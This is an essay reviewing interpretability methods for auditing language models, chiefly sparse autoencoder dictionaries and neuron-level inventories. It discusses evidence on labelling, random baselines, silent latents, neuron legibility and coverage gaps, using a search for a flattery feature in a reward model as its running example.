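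*Scaling Monosemanticity* reported a dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. In June, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 98.2% of its performance, on a scale where deleting the activations counts as zero. This standard measure can make a dictionary look better than it is, because deleting the activations does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well. By another measure, the model with reconstructed activations predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

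Much of the public work since then has aimed to cover every layer of openly available models. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models. Building it used about 15% as much computation as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and required storing 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every layer of all the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. It required about 110 petabytes of storage, and its dictionaries and related tools have over 1 trillion parameters, more than 35 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model. It uses a training method called Matryoshka, in which smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one must also reconstruct the activations on their own. *Qwen-Scope* followed in May 2026 with dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen models. Each dictionary has between about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, far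 fewer than the largest dictionaries of 2024.

An auditor of one of these models can download a dictionary instead of training one. For a reward model built on one of them, the auditor may need to train a new one, because further training changes the activations and the old dictionary may fit them badly. Training a single dictionary takes fairly little compute. *Less is Enough* reports 4.4 hours on four H100 processors for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained each dictionary on 500 million tokens of text in about 12 hours on one A100.

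### Labelling the latents

The directions in a new dictionary have no labels, and nobody can inspect a million latents by hand, so researchers usually use a language model to label them. Korznikov and colleagues followed the common procedure. For each latent, they gave GPT-4o mini up to 15 of the passages that activated it most and prompted it for a short description, such as "sentiment terms". They then gave a second copy of the model the description, 50 passages that activated the latent and 50 random ones that did not, and had it classify each passage as activating or not. The label's score is the share of passages classified correctly.

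The test has several variants. In fuzzing, the model sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the latent is active on those tokens. In simulation, which is older and takes more compute, the model predicts how active the latent is on each token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* used Claude 3 Opus to rate how well a description matched the activating text, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match.

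A label can score well and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the label "stop" got a high score. This is especially likely when the label is tested against random passages, because few of them contain the word "stop". They expect the problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose latents are more specific. A latent labelled "praise" might respond only to praise of the user's writing, for example, and an auditor couldn't tell that from the label.

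An auditor looking for one property can find candidate latents without relying on labels. *Qwen-Scope* describes a contrastive method that runs examples with and without the property through the SAE and looks for the latents whose average strengths differ most. Some of these differences will be due to chance or to other differences between the two sets of examples.

### Comparing with random networks

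Good labels do not by themselves show that a dictionary has found what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training SAEs on networks with random weights, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and prepared five versions of each. One was the trained model and another was the model before any training. In two more, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the token vectors. The last version was a control in which every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, so the activations had no stable relation to the text. They trained TopK dictionaries with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens, sampled 100 latents from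 each dictionary, and scored the latents' labels by fuzzing.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models, which fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

Text is full of sparse patterns, and a random network preserves many of them, so its latents can respond to real properties of the text, such as the presence of a particular word. The score doesn't show whether training had anything to do with this. Heap and colleagues found that a better measure was the entropy of a latent's activity across different tokens, which is low for a latent that responds to a single token. This entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features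 were becoming more abstract, but not in the random models. A latent that responds to flattery in many different words is therefore stronger evidence of learning than one that responds only to "brilliant".

### Comparing with random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. Most of their tests used dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, whose activations are vectors of 2,304 numbers. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, they trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

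The headline comparison was between fully trained dictionaries and the most successful baselines:

| Test | Fully trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automated labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in reading a named concept from a latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test replaces the latents for "Paris" with some of those for "Tokyo", for example, and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still predicts that its inhabitants speak French.

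The soft-frozen baseline leaves a lot of room for learning, so these numbers are less damaging than they look. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in a direction chosen by training. The fully frozen baselines did worse on some tests, reconstructing only about 0.6 of the variance and scoring around 0.6 on editing. But even a dictionary with completely random decoder directions matched the trained one at reading concepts from single latents, with both scoring 0.70 in one comparison. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, there is usually one that tracks a given concept well enough.

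Korznikov and colleagues also tested four kinds of SAE on synthetic data with known features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 despite reconstructing about 67% of the variance. In another test, some features were much rarer than others, as they presumably are in real networks. All four kinds reconstructed 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

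It is unclear how far this carries over to real networks. The synthetic features occurred independently, which Korznikov and colleagues think makes the task easier than the real one. On the other hand, 20 active features in 100 dimensions is much more crowded than the 80 to 320 active latents they allowed in Gemma's 2,304. Either way, good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general, and suggest that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE should show that it clearly beats the frozen versions. An auditor could reasonably ask the same of any dictionary.

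### Controlling false discoveries

An auditor who searches 30,000 latents for a connection with flattery will find some that appear connected only by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method from statistics to limit such mistakes. The method gives each latent a synthetic double, called a knockoff, which has the same pattern of correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own with the property under study. If a latent predicts the property no better than its knockoff does, its apparent connection is probably due to chance.

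The experiment used a dictionary of 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activity, generated their knockoffs, and fitted one classifier to all 1,024. Each latent then gets a score W, the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight. For a latent with no real connection to sentiment, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are flukes:

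estimated share of false discoveries = (1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t)

The method picks the lowest threshold t at which this share is at most the chosen limit, here 10%. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it. To meet the 10% limit, at most 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or below.

This is an improvement on picking the latents that look best. But the guarantee depends on a good statistical model of the latents, and Enkhbayar used a Gaussian one, which is a doubtful fit for quantities that are often exactly zero. The guarantee also covers only the latents that passed. Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, which seems too strong. Some may represent things unrelated to sentiment, and others may have a real connection to it that the test was too weak to detect. The analysis also left out the 32,256 less active latents. The method therefore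 helps show that certain latents carry information about a property, but provides little evidence that no others do. It also doesn't test whether the network uses any of them.

### Checking that a latent fires when it should

Most labelling starts from the passages that activate a latent, so it reveals little about relevant passages that fail to activate it. To measure how often this happens, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*) collected 15 activating passages for each latent, asked GPT-4.1 mini to write ten new ones like them, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. The method does not use the label, so a badly worded label cannot distort the result.

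They applied it to a Gemma Scope dictionary with 1 million latents. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new passages do not seem to explain these failures. Human judges found 79% of 62 passages that had failed to activate their latents indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate them.

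The six per cent figure is probably an underestimate. Tian and colleagues had to leave out latents that were too rare or that stopped responding when they shortened the passages. This excluded 79% of their sample from this dictionary and may have favoured simpler latents. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got wider. One known cause is absorption, in which a more specific latent takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover.

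Low sensitivity is a particular problem for claims that something is absent. If a "flattery" latent activates on only a fifth of flattering answers, its inactivity on a new answer is very weak evidence that the answer isn't flattering.

### Steering, and latents that never fire

The remaining check is to intervene. Steering adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation and lets the network carry on from there:

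h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens whatever the direction represents, and a negative α suppresses it. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a model given an English prompt switched to Chinese halfway through its answer. The researchers found a highly active latent for Chinese text, suppressed it, and got an answer in English. In another example, strengthening a latent for classical Chinese shifted a modern story to a classical style.

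Steering is valuable evidence because the SAE's training ignores what the network does with an activation, so if a latent's label also predicts the effect of steering, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But steering shows only that the network responds to the direction when someone adds it. The latent may still detect the labelled concept poorly or not at all.

Bal's audit, published in July 2026, contains cases of this. Bal took the 22 features stored in the small synthetic network, found the latent whose direction best matched each one, and presented each feature alone 500 times. In the good dictionary, with k set to 4, the matching latent never fired for two of the 22 features, although its direction matched almost perfectly. The network had stored some features in pairs, at opposite ends of one direction, like f₁ and f₂ in h = f₁ − f₂. The SAE learned one latent for each pair.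 That latent's direction fits both features apart from the sign, but the encoder passes only positive values, so the latent is active for one feature and inactive for the other.

Steering still worked on the silent features. Pushing one of these latents in the negative direction raised the corresponding feature about 310 times as much as it disturbed the others on average. An auditor who relied on steering would have judged the latent a success, but a monitor built on it would never have triggered.

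Bal reports that up to 77% of recovered features are inert in this way, but that figure comes from a deliberately poor dictionary, with k set to 13, in which 17 of the 22 best-matching latents never fired. Most of those 17 did not match closely enough to count as recovered by the usual standard, a cosine similarity of 0.90. When Bal retrained the poor dictionary with stricter controls on the software, 18 features met the standard, and 3 of their latents never fired.

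Evidence from real language models is limited so far. Bal tested 83 concepts against a published dictionary for GPT-2 small, using a looser standard of 0.50 because the true directions are unknown. Seven concepts matched a latent, but one of the seven matching latents never fired. More worryingly, one latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

Testing for silent latents takes very little compute because it only requires running known examples through the encoder once. For a latent that supposedly represents flattery, an auditor can take a few hundred flattering answers, preferably from a different source than the ones used to find the latent, and count how many make it fire.

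## Using neurons as the inventory instead

An auditor could avoid many of the problems of feature dictionaries by using the network's neurons as the inventory instead. This could work if most neurons are legible, meaning that a person can say briefly what each one does. The list of neurons is finite, takes no training and has no reconstruction error, and two auditors of the same network would start from the same list. Researchers largely gave up on neurons because so many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things, but several papers from 2026 suggest that they gave up too early.

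In a transformer, the neurons are in the MLP blocks, which alternate with attention. In most recent language models, a neuron computes one number, a, from the incoming activation x, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector v to the residual stream:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

contribution to the residual stream = a × v

Training sets the vectors g, u and v. SiLU is similar to ReLU but smooth, so the first factor is close to zero when g · x is very negative. The second factor can have either sign, so one neuron can push the residual stream in two opposite directions. Each sign of a is a pole of the neuron, and the two poles can have different functions.

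### A famous circuit, reinterpreted

Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* makes the boldest case for using neurons as the inventory. It mainly argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, calls the argument a working hypothesis.

Some of that evidence came from the image classifier InceptionV1. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they and their colleagues presented it in *Zoom In* (2020) as a case of superposition. They interpreted the circuit as storing "car" in a pattern across the dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses this pattern, and that the circuit shows ordinary generalisation and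 composition. To Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with this structure. Another well-known example was a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape shared by both.

This weakens a famous example, but "no later neuron reads this pattern" is a claim of absence, so it is only as reliable as the search behind it. Superposition also occurs in the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, whether or not it occurs in InceptionV1.

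Cammarata attributes most of the remaining neurons with several meanings to what the essay calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops, it starts to detect things related to what it first detected. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

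This fits reasonably well with the example from Bricken and colleagues in which a neuron lowers the loss by responding to two features instead of one. In that example, each feature predicts a different token, so any pair is as good as any other. In real text, related features often predict similar tokens, so combining them should raise the loss less. The disagreement is about what happens when a network runs out of capacity. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones used coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of mixtures of unrelated features.

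### Legibility figures from 2023 and 2026

Cammarata's figures for recent networks are far higher than the 2023 figures that the essay cites for comparison:

| Network or project | Result |
|---|---|
| One-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Median neuron scored 0 out of 14 |
| OpenAI's automated labelling project, 2023 | About 1.7% of neurons interpretable, on the most generous measure |
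| InceptionV1 with an improved architecture, 2026 | 99–100% of neurons in the last layer easily interpretable |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | About 90% of neuron poles with one main job, 7% with two related jobs, 2–4% not yet understood |

The InceptionV1 figure comes from a retrained network. In the original, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames this mainly on flaws in the architecture and partly on weak tools. Fixing the flaws didn't require changing the network's size or training data. Auditors can't usually retrain the network they are auditing, but Cammarata thinks newer models already benefit from similar improvements. The Qwen figures are estimates from preliminary audits, and Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

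The old and new figures also measure different things. The current standard is fairly lenient, because it counts a neuron as having one main function even if it has minor related ones. This can't fully explain the difference between the figures, since a score of 0 in 2023 meant that the rater could form no hypothesis about the neuron. A fairer comparison would apply the same rubric to old and new models.

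The percentages depend heavily on how many weak activations the rater counts. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose it responds to 100 passages about the Titanic at strength 10 and to 900 about other voyages at strength 2. A rater who ignores activations below half the maximum sees only the Titanic passages, while one who reads the 500 strongest passages finds 400 about other voyages. Cammarata says that including weak activations mostly adds related topics. Cammarata also says that in small samples examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted.

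Labelling tools can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated because the tool looked only at the preceding text and missed that the next word was "boat".

Cammarata regards the overall score as a rough guide and doesn't think its exact value matters much. The threshold, however, matters a great deal to an auditor, because if the labels describe only strong activations, thousands of neurons could respond weakly to flattery without any being listed as a flattery neuron.

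### Deleting and predicting activations

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router picks a few groups of neurons, called experts, to run on each token.

In one test, setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that weak activations contribute little on average, but they could still matter a lot in rare cases, which an auditor may care about. The loss would rise by the same 2.9% if it nearly quadrupled on a typical 1% of tokens and stayed the same on the rest.

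Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether another model could use it. With the descriptions, the model predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy. But the comparison passages were random text, so an overly broad description could pass, as with SAE latents. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This reversed some of the damage done by deleting the neuron, 73% of the most the method could have reversed.

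inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the deletion test to 23 open models and asked how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models, by between 1.4 and 6 times.

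They also point out that Tigges and colleagues left a "shared" expert, which runs on every token, untouched. If that expert is included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared with the 7.8% that the original figure implies. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into similar groups. inneratom-ai have not yet checked whether this is true of the Goodfire model.

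These results make the job look larger, but they concern sparsity. Even if a network used 286,000 neurons per token, each neuron could still have a clear label. The evidence in the post therefore doesn't fully support its title. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure directly with a labelling study.

### The wider reception

The essay got an enthusiastic response online, and one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the company was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

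The news report on the essay also quotes several critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the study of modular addition, finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% may both be defensible, because knowing what each neuron responds to is much less than knowing how a million of them produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

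*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides independent support for using neurons. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes neurons fire and what neurons add to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. However, a neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

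### What a list of neurons could rule out

Neurons are useful to an auditor mainly because they can be deleted exactly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They ranked the neurons by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributes to the difference between the two verbs, then kept the top neurons and set all the others to their average activations.

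When researchers kept about 200 neurons and set the rest to their averages, the model performed almost as well as with all of them. When they set only those 200 to their averages, the neurons' contribution to the behaviour almost disappeared. Circuits built from SAE latents needed about as many parts, and SAEs also leave an error term for what they fail to reconstruct. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because researchers measured the combined output of each MLP block instead of the individual neurons, which made circuits about 100 times larger.

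An auditor could use this method to support a claim such as "hardly any other neurons contribute to agreement in these sentences", even without a label for a single neuron. But the claim covers only neurons. The measure of success was

faithfulness = (circuit − all neurons averaged) / (full model − all neurons averaged)

where each term is the model's preference for the right verb. Suppose this preference is 4 in the full model, 3.9 with the chosen 200 neurons, and 1 with every neuron set to its average. Faithfulness is 2.9/3, or 97%, and the 1 point that survives without any neurons drops out of the calculation. Attention may well be responsible for that point.

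A list of neurons leaves out part of the network. In the modular addition network, some of the multiplication happened in attention, so even a perfect list of neurons would have missed it. The residual stream may be a bigger gap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, because the stream has a much greater need for compression. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that MLP blocks are already fairly tractable, but he expects researchers to need different tools for the residual stream and for attention. This gap matters for reward models because they compute their scores from the residual stream.

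Properties spread over many neurons are also easy to miss. If 1,000 neurons each added 0.002 points to a reward model's score when an answer flattered the user, the total would be 2 points, enough to give the flattering answer an 88% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. None of the 1,000 would look important alone. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But they add that these neurons generally represent related concepts, so an auditor who looked at them together might recognise the fact.

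There is some evidence that single neurons miss useful information. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations based on neurons were less complete than those based on the main directions of variation in the activations. AlexNet is much older than the models in Cammarata's audits, so this result is weaker evidence about them.

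There are too many unexplained neurons to ignore. inneratom-ai's figures imply that the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, has about 1.3 million neurons. If 2–4% of the poles in a model of that size can't be explained, that is between 50,000 and 110,000 poles, any of which could respond to the property the auditor wants to exclude.

An auditor can miss a relevant neuron because of its label, even when the neuron is understood. A search for "do it yourself" would miss a neuron labelled "iy". Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but its automated description doesn't mention John. A search for flattery should therefore cover what neurons add as well as what activates them.

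It is difficult to fill these gaps by reading the connections between neurons from the weights, even with a perfect list of features. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain why in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. All the connections pass through the same limited residual stream, so two features that never occur together can have a large weight between them that does nothing useful. An auditor could mistake such a weight for a path from flattery to the score. Running the network on real text would show that it doesn't use the path, but only for the text that the auditor tried.

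The labels also depend on the choice of text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Such tests matter because ordinary text, even in very large amounts, doesn't show everything a neuron can do. Tigges and colleagues used the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is also impressive evidence for the descriptions. A language model trained against a reward model might find such passages too.

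## Measuring what an inventory misses

Failing to find a feature in an inventory is evidence that the network doesn't represent it only if the inventory would probably have included it otherwise. Unlike a list of neurons, which is complete, a dictionary leaves some features out. Nobody can count the missing features, but an auditor can measure the traces they leave.

### Structure in the error

The most direct trace of what an inventory misses is the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, often called dark matter. In 2024 Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that much of this error is not random noise that an auditor could ignore. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same passages poorly as smaller ones did.

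Some of the predictable half may consist of features that the dictionary has not learned yet. Engels and colleagues found fewer such features in the other half, which suggests that the two halves have different causes. But an auditor can't infer the number of missing features from the predictable share. A dictionary that had every feature but understated each strength by a tenth would leave a perfectly predictable error of about a tenth of the activation.

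It is also hard to say how large an error is acceptable. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, expressed the error in terms of training computation, as Gao and colleagues did for GPT-4, and got similar or worse results. With a leading SAE of the time inserted at one layer, a language model typically predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a circuit requires SAEs at several layers, which could increase the error. In the replies, Leo Gao basically agreed that computation is the better scale, and Neel Nanda pointed out that the conversion depends on a scaling curve that is hard to establish.

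Bushnaq adds that a dictionary could capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. This is because the loss is averaged over all tokens. Suppose the network needs a certain feature on one token in a million, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 5. The average loss then rises by 0.000005, which is too small to detect in an evaluation. A dictionary could therefore miss thousands of rare features and still score very well on loss.

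### Rare concepts and failed searches

*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers could find latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. A concept was more likely to have its own latent if it was common in the training text. The researchers estimated that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents, more than 80 times as many as their largest had.

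A dictionary with no latent for a particular borough could still represent it with several broader latents, such as one for London and one for local government, but someone searching the labels for that borough would find nothing.

The borough example can also be extended to measure coverage. The auditor lists concepts similar in kind and frequency to the one being audited, confirms that the network has learned each of them, and counts how many have a latent. A latent should count only if it fires on most texts that contain the concept and on few that do not. The share of concepts with a latent estimates the chance that the dictionary would have contained the feature the auditor failed to find.

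Suppose that coverage is 60% and that, before searching, the auditor thought there was a 50% chance that the network has the feature. Out of 100 such cases, the feature is present in 50. The search finds 30 of these and misses 20. It also finds nothing in the 50 cases where the feature is absent, so 20 of the 70 failed searches are misses:

P(present | no latent found) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 29%

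The search has lowered the probability from 50% to 29%, which is far from ruling the feature out. The result also depends on the starting probability. Any large language model is trained on a great deal of flattery, so 90% might be more reasonable than 50% for a flattery feature in a reward model built on one.

| Coverage | Chance that the feature is present after a failed search, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
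|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 78% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

These numbers hold only if the auditor recognises the right latent whenever there is one. If poor labels hide a fifth of the latents, effective coverage falls from 60% to 48%, and the 29% rises to 34%. The coverage estimate is also uncertain because it is based on only 32 boroughs. With sampling error alone, true coverage could be between about 43% and 77%, which would put the 29% figure between 19% and 36%.

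Searching a second dictionary helps only if it misses different features from the first. If the two dictionaries missed features independently, a second failed search would lower the probability that the model represents the concept from 29% to 14%. If both missed the same rare features, the probability would stay at 29%. Rare concepts are hard for any dictionary to learn, so the true figure is probably closer to 29%.

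The choice of comparable concepts is perhaps the weakest point. Flattery comes up much more often than any London borough, so a large dictionary is more likely to have a latent for it. But flattery also takes many forms, which creates a different kind of gap.

### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary can contain a concept and still have no latent that fires whenever the concept is present. In feature splitting, several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad latent from a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues saw a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for digits, letters and encoded characters. In absorption, the broad latent remains but fails to fire on some examples of its concept. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues described a latent for words starting with S that did not fire on "short", which had its own latent.

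Both follow from the penalty on total strength. Suppose a network represents "dog" and "labrador" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and adds them together for a text about a labrador. A dictionary with one latent for each direction reconstructs this text perfectly, with a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2. Another dictionary could keep the "dog" latent but point its second latent halfway between the two directions. That second latent alone, at a strength of √2 (about 1.41), also reconstructs the text perfectly. With λ at 0.4, this lowers the penalty by 0.23 on every text about a labrador. The "dog" latent still activates for other dogs, but not for labradors.

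A rule like TopK does not penalize strength, but it can create a similar incentive, because using one latent instead of two leaves room for another.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that this is unavoidable for an ideal dictionary with an L1 penalty. If no small change to the latents can lower the loss, then every pair of latents has to satisfy a condition that links the angle between their directions to when they fire. Let z₁ and z₂ be the strengths of the two latents, m₂ the average of z₂, and θ the angle. If z₂ is sometimes zero, the condition is

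1 − (highest z₂ while z₁ = 0) / m₂ ≤ cos θ ≤ 1 − (lowest z₂ while z₁ = 0) / m₂

and the same must hold with the latents swapped. For unrelated latents this is easy to satisfy. If latent 2 ranges from zero to ten times its average while latent 1 is off, then cos θ can be anything from −9 to 1, which allows every angle. But if latent 1 is "dog" and latent 2 is "labrador", then latent 2 is always zero while latent 1 is off. Both limits become 1, so the two latents must point in the same direction and are really one latent. No ideal dictionary can have a separate latent that fires only when another one does, even if the network itself represents both concepts.

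Splitting and absorption both avoid the condition by making the latents mutually exclusive. Dorrell describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". An auditor who finds a "praise" latent should therefore check whether other latents represent praise of particular things, such as the user's code, and measure all of these latents together.

Second, a concept can stay in a dictionary's error indefinitely if it varies freely while each latent is off, as an unrelated concept does, but not if it occurs only alongside an existing latent. For example, if a dictionary has a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent, the best choice is to tilt the "dog" direction slightly towards "labrador". The missing concept then distorts another concept's entry instead of having its own.

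Making the dictionary wider doesn't stop splitting either. Whenever two latents fire on the same activation, a third pointing straight at that activation could reconstruct it with less total strength. With enough latents, the ideal dictionary has one for each distinct direction from a central point to the activations. A new latent stops being useful only when every activation's error has length at most λ/2, so even the widest dictionary can leave a weak feature in the error.

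Dorrell tested the conditions on a published SAE for the eighth layer of GPT-2 small, trained on English web text. Among the roughly 3,700 latents that fired often enough to test, none of the 14 million pairs broke the pairwise condition. English Wikipedia produced no violations either, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. Violations also became more common when Dorrell applied the SAE to layers further from the eighth. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active every time a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" fired. In code, a latent for stray spaces fired on all indentation, while a latent that represents islands and beaches in ordinary web text fired only on nested indentation, so the first was active whenever the second was.

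A violation means that a dictionary fitted to the new text would have had different latents. Auditors can therefore easily check whether a published dictionary suits the answers they want to study. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the conditions describe a well-optimised dictionary, not what the network represents. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, and they apply to an ideal dictionary without the limits of a real encoder.

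### Too few active latents

Splitting depends partly on how many latents a dictionary may use at once. Bal's synthetic test showed that allowing too many is harmful, but *Sparse but Wrong* finds that allowing too few is also harmful and probably more common.

Its smallest experiment has five features in 20 dimensions, with an average of two present at a time. One feature tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE that was allowed an average of two active latents recovered all five features. When the limit was lowered to 1.8, the SAE mixed some of the first feature into the latents for the other four, even though training had started from the correct answer. When the first feature tended not to occur with the others, the SAE mixed in a negative amount of it instead. In a language model, this could give a latent for French poetry a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature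 because the two rarely appear together.

Mixing features lets the wrong dictionary achieve a lower reconstruction error than the correct one. In a larger test with 50 features, an average of 11 were present, but the SAE could use only five latents. The trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary built from the true features under the same limit. An auditor who chose between them by reconstruction error would reject the correct one.

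The paper suggests a way to find the right limit on active latents without knowing the true features. Mixing makes latents resemble each other, so the average absolute cosine between pairs of their directions should be lowest at the right limit. This held in the synthetic tests, and on Gemma 2 2B the limit chosen this way also gave the best results when the researchers used the latents to detect known concepts. By this measure, most commonly used dictionaries allow too few active latents. If a search of one of these dictionaries finds no flattery latent, flattery may be spread in small amounts over many latents with other names.

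A limit that was too low affected all the latents, but many were still correct when the limit was too high. Training could recover from a high starting limit but not fully from a low one. It is therefore safer to start high and reduce the limit, although Bal's results suggest that stopping too early is risky.

### Different seeds and different widths

If a dictionary were a list of the network's features, training it again should produce roughly the same list. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights. Only about 30% of the 131,072 latents in a dictionary had a counterpart in a dictionary trained with a different seed.

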